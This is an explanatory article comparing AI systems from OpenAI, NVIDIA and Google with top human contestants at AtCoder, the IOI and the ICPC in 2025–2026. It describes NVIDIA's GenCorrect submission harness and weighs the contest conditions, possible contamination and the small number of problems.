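| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human |
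|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved | solved |
| B | 900 | solved | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved last | not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

The last column follows from the scores. No human finalist solved C or E, and the only way to reach 4,300 points without them is to solve A, B and D.

OpenAI's system solved C in under an hour but needed about three hours for D, which a person also solved. AtCoder had assigned D a much higher value, so its estimate of difficulty matched the system's results better than the people's on these two problems. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion, said that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had tried before. According to Dębiak, earlier systems had either solved a problem quickly or made no progress, while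 this one kept making progress on problems it had failed to solve for hours.

The system had no internet access. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation, and said models from six months earlier would have failed on most of the problems. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used. Since a winner has no finite performance rating, the result can't show how far ahead of the finalists the system was in Elo points.

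### NVIDIA's system at IOI 2026

NVIDIA has published much more about how its system works. Ficek and colleagues built a harness called GenCorrect around Nemotron-3-Ultra, the larger of the two models they had trained on contest problems. It makes ten submissions in each of five rounds, using all 50 that the IOI allows.

In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for the problem. The harness discards those that don't compile or are otherwise invalid, then selects ten that differ as much as possible, because ten near copies would probably all fail for the same reason. It starts with one promising program and repeatedly adds the program c with the largest value of

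min over z of [1 − sim(c, z)],

where z runs over the programs already selected and sim measures how similar two programs are. Suppose that two have been selected. A candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them gets the smaller of 0.1 and 0.8, or 0.1. A candidate with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 gets 0.5, so it goes first, because it isn't close to either.

These ten programs become the centres of ten clusters. Every other program joins the cluster whose centre it most resembles, and the harness submits the most promising program from each cluster. It makes all these choices before it receives any official scores for the round.

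The harness then returns the scores to the model and records the best result so far for each subtask. If the model has solved the first two subtasks but not the third, the next prompt includes this information and three earlier programs. The harness chooses these programs to preserve what works, address the unsolved subtasks and keep some variety.

Ficek and colleagues tested GenCorrect on the problems from IOI 2025, where the gold threshold was 438.3. Their general version of Ultra scored 304 with one program per problem, 344 after the first round and 502 after the fifth. Submitting 200 programs written without feedback would have scored 505, so GenCorrect did about as well with a quarter of the submissions, though it generated up to 1,000 programs.

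On the ICPC 2025 problems, the same model solved 9.0 after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that feedback helps less when the judge reports only success or failure, without scores for subtasks.

For the live run in August 2026, they changed three things:

- They trained Ultra on solutions by GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised its score for a single attempt on IOI 2025 from 50.7% to 59.4%, with slightly shorter answers.
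- They stored the model's numbers less precisely, which lowered that score to 52.8% but let each processor produce text 3.7 times as fast. With a fixed time limit, they preferred more attempts to better ones.
- In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200. It also wrote programs that generated 100 test inputs and a script that scored the candidates on them, and the harness submitted the ten with the highest scores.

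The system could therefore write up to 1,800 programs per problem. If each were as long as the system's answers on IOI 2025, about 84,000 tokens, a single problem would take roughly 150 million tokens. At its peak, the run used 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors.

It scored 535.4 out of 600. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that the gold threshold was 361.12 and that the best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

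NVIDIA's system was not an IOI contestant, the organisers did not supervise its run, and its score is not in the official rankings. Readers therefore depend on NVIDIA's account of the ten-hour run. The company plans to release the model and the code, which would let others test the system on these problems but not confirm how the live run went.

After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of GenCorrect five more times on the same problems. The runs averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls within this range, so there is no clear evidence that the special last round helped. At least one of the five runs would have finished just behind Xu, so the system's lead over the best contestant is less secure than its lead over the gold threshold, which even the worst run exceeded by 134 points.

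Newer models have done better on the same problems, though not in live contests. In October, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reported scores of 100% for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra on three years of IOI problems, including those from 2026. Each model worked as a single agent without internet access. It could test its programs on the examples and its own inputs, but had to submit one final solution without seeing any official scores first. The average cost per test was about $5 for Argon and $6.50 for Astra.

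Vals AI says that the 2026 problems came out after these models had been trained. Astra was released only weeks after the contest and Argon soon after that, so the claim depends on training dates that outsiders can't check. If Vals AI is right, two general models matched or beat NVIDIA's system on every problem without 50 submissions or feedback from the judges.

### How closely the conditions matched

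The table compares the conditions in five of the live runs. "Hardware" refers to the computers that ran the model.

| | IOI 2024, OpenAI | AtCoder heuristic 2025, OpenAI | ICPC 2025, Google | AtCoder algorithm 2026, OpenAI | IOI 2026, NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours, starting 10 minutes late | 7 hours | 10 hours over two days |
| Internet | same rules as people | same rules as people | ICPC rules | none | none |
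| Submissions | 50 per problem | one every 5 minutes | 20-minute penalty for a failure | 5-minute penalty for a failure | 50 per problem |
| Hardware | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | up to 760 processors |
| Parallel attempts | 10,000 per subtask | undisclosed | several agents | undisclosed | 200 per round, then 1,000 |
| Supervision | OpenAI's own account | official exhibition match | organisers guided the run and accepted the solutions | official exhibition match | none |
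| Sponsorship | none reported | OpenAI sponsored the event | none reported | OpenAI sponsored the event | none reported |

Heise online reports that all entrants in the 2025 heuristic final used identical hardware supplied by AtCoder, though this almost certainly does not include the computers that ran OpenAI's model. The ICPC organisers confirmed that Google's submitted solutions were correct, but did not examine its system or model.

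In July 2025, as several AI developers were about to report results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that differences of this kind can decide a medal. He imagined a team leader who might give six students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions, let them search the internet, have them all work on one problem together, and submit only the best of their answers. If the team does badly, the leader might withdraw it and tell nobody. Tao wrote that students who would not win bronze under the normal rules might win gold under some of these changes.

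In OpenAI's 2024 results, for example, changing the submission limit alone moved o1-ioi from no medal to gold. Developers can reply that they kept to the official time and submission limits in later contests, which answers part of the argument. In the 2026 runs, the systems couldn't search the internet, and OpenAI's 2025 heuristic entry worked without human help for all ten hours.

Having the same time limit doesn't mean doing the same amount of work, though. NVIDIA's system was like a very large team whose members all work on the same problem, share their results after each round and submit only their most promising programs. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the run compares whole systems under the same time and submission limits, rather than a model and a person with equal resources. At the ICPC, the rules required three students to take turns at one keyboard, while Gemini's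 agents each ran their own code.

A company that wants to know whether AI can solve a hard, clearly defined problem by the end of the day may not care how many processors it takes, as long as it can afford them. But the number matters a great deal when comparing one model's reasoning with one person's. Vals AI's test is more useful for that comparison, even though it was not live, because each model had to commit to a single solution per problem.

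Tao's last point, about quiet withdrawal, applies to some of these contests but not others. AtCoder's contest page announced both matches against OpenAI's agent and offered a special prize of 600,000 yen to anyone who beat it and came first, so OpenAI could not have hidden a defeat. An unofficial entrant can stay silent after a bad result. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA discarded an earlier attempt, but if ten companies ran systems on the same problems and only the best published its score, readers would overestimate what such systems usually achieve.

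### Unpublished problems and small samples

Ficek and colleagues call their IOI 2026 run strictly prospective because it took place before the problems were public. No solution could have been in the training data, and without internet access the system couldn't find one during the run. The 2026 score is a fairer measure than their results on IOI 2025. They had removed the 2025 problems from their own training data but then, sensibly, used them to decide how to set up the system for 2026.

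An unpublished problem can still resemble one the model was trained on and require only a familiar technique. The algorithm final is better evidence of original problem-solving, because AtCoder's finals are known for problems that take a lot of thought and relatively little programming.

The number of problems is also very small. If a system solves all of n independent problems of similar difficulty, the lowest success rate p that is still compatible with this at the 95% level satisfies

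p^n = 0.05.

For the 12 problems of ICPC 2025, p is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. For the five problems of the algorithm final, it is about 55%. Solving every problem in either contest therefore falls well short of showing that a system can solve any such problem. A heuristic final has only one problem, so it can't show how a system's performance varies between problems.

Between July and October 2026, different systems from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Google reached or passed the level of the best people on problems from AtCoder and the IOI. Together, these results are more convincing than a single contest, because five problems might happen to suit one system but luck is unlikely to explain every result.

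More contests can't show how well these systems do ordinary software work, because contest problems are self-contained and clearly specified. The heuristic division is somewhat closer to industry, since its problems resemble delivery planning and factory scheduling, but AtCoder still defines the goal precisely and scores every attempt.

OpenAI's early results suggest that progress in contests carries over unevenly to other programming. From o1-preview to o1, the estimated Codeforces rating rose by 415 points. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file programming projects, the share solved at the first attempt rose by 3 percentage points, to 64%. The standard error of such a score is about 6 points, so that gain could be chance. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 8.6 points.
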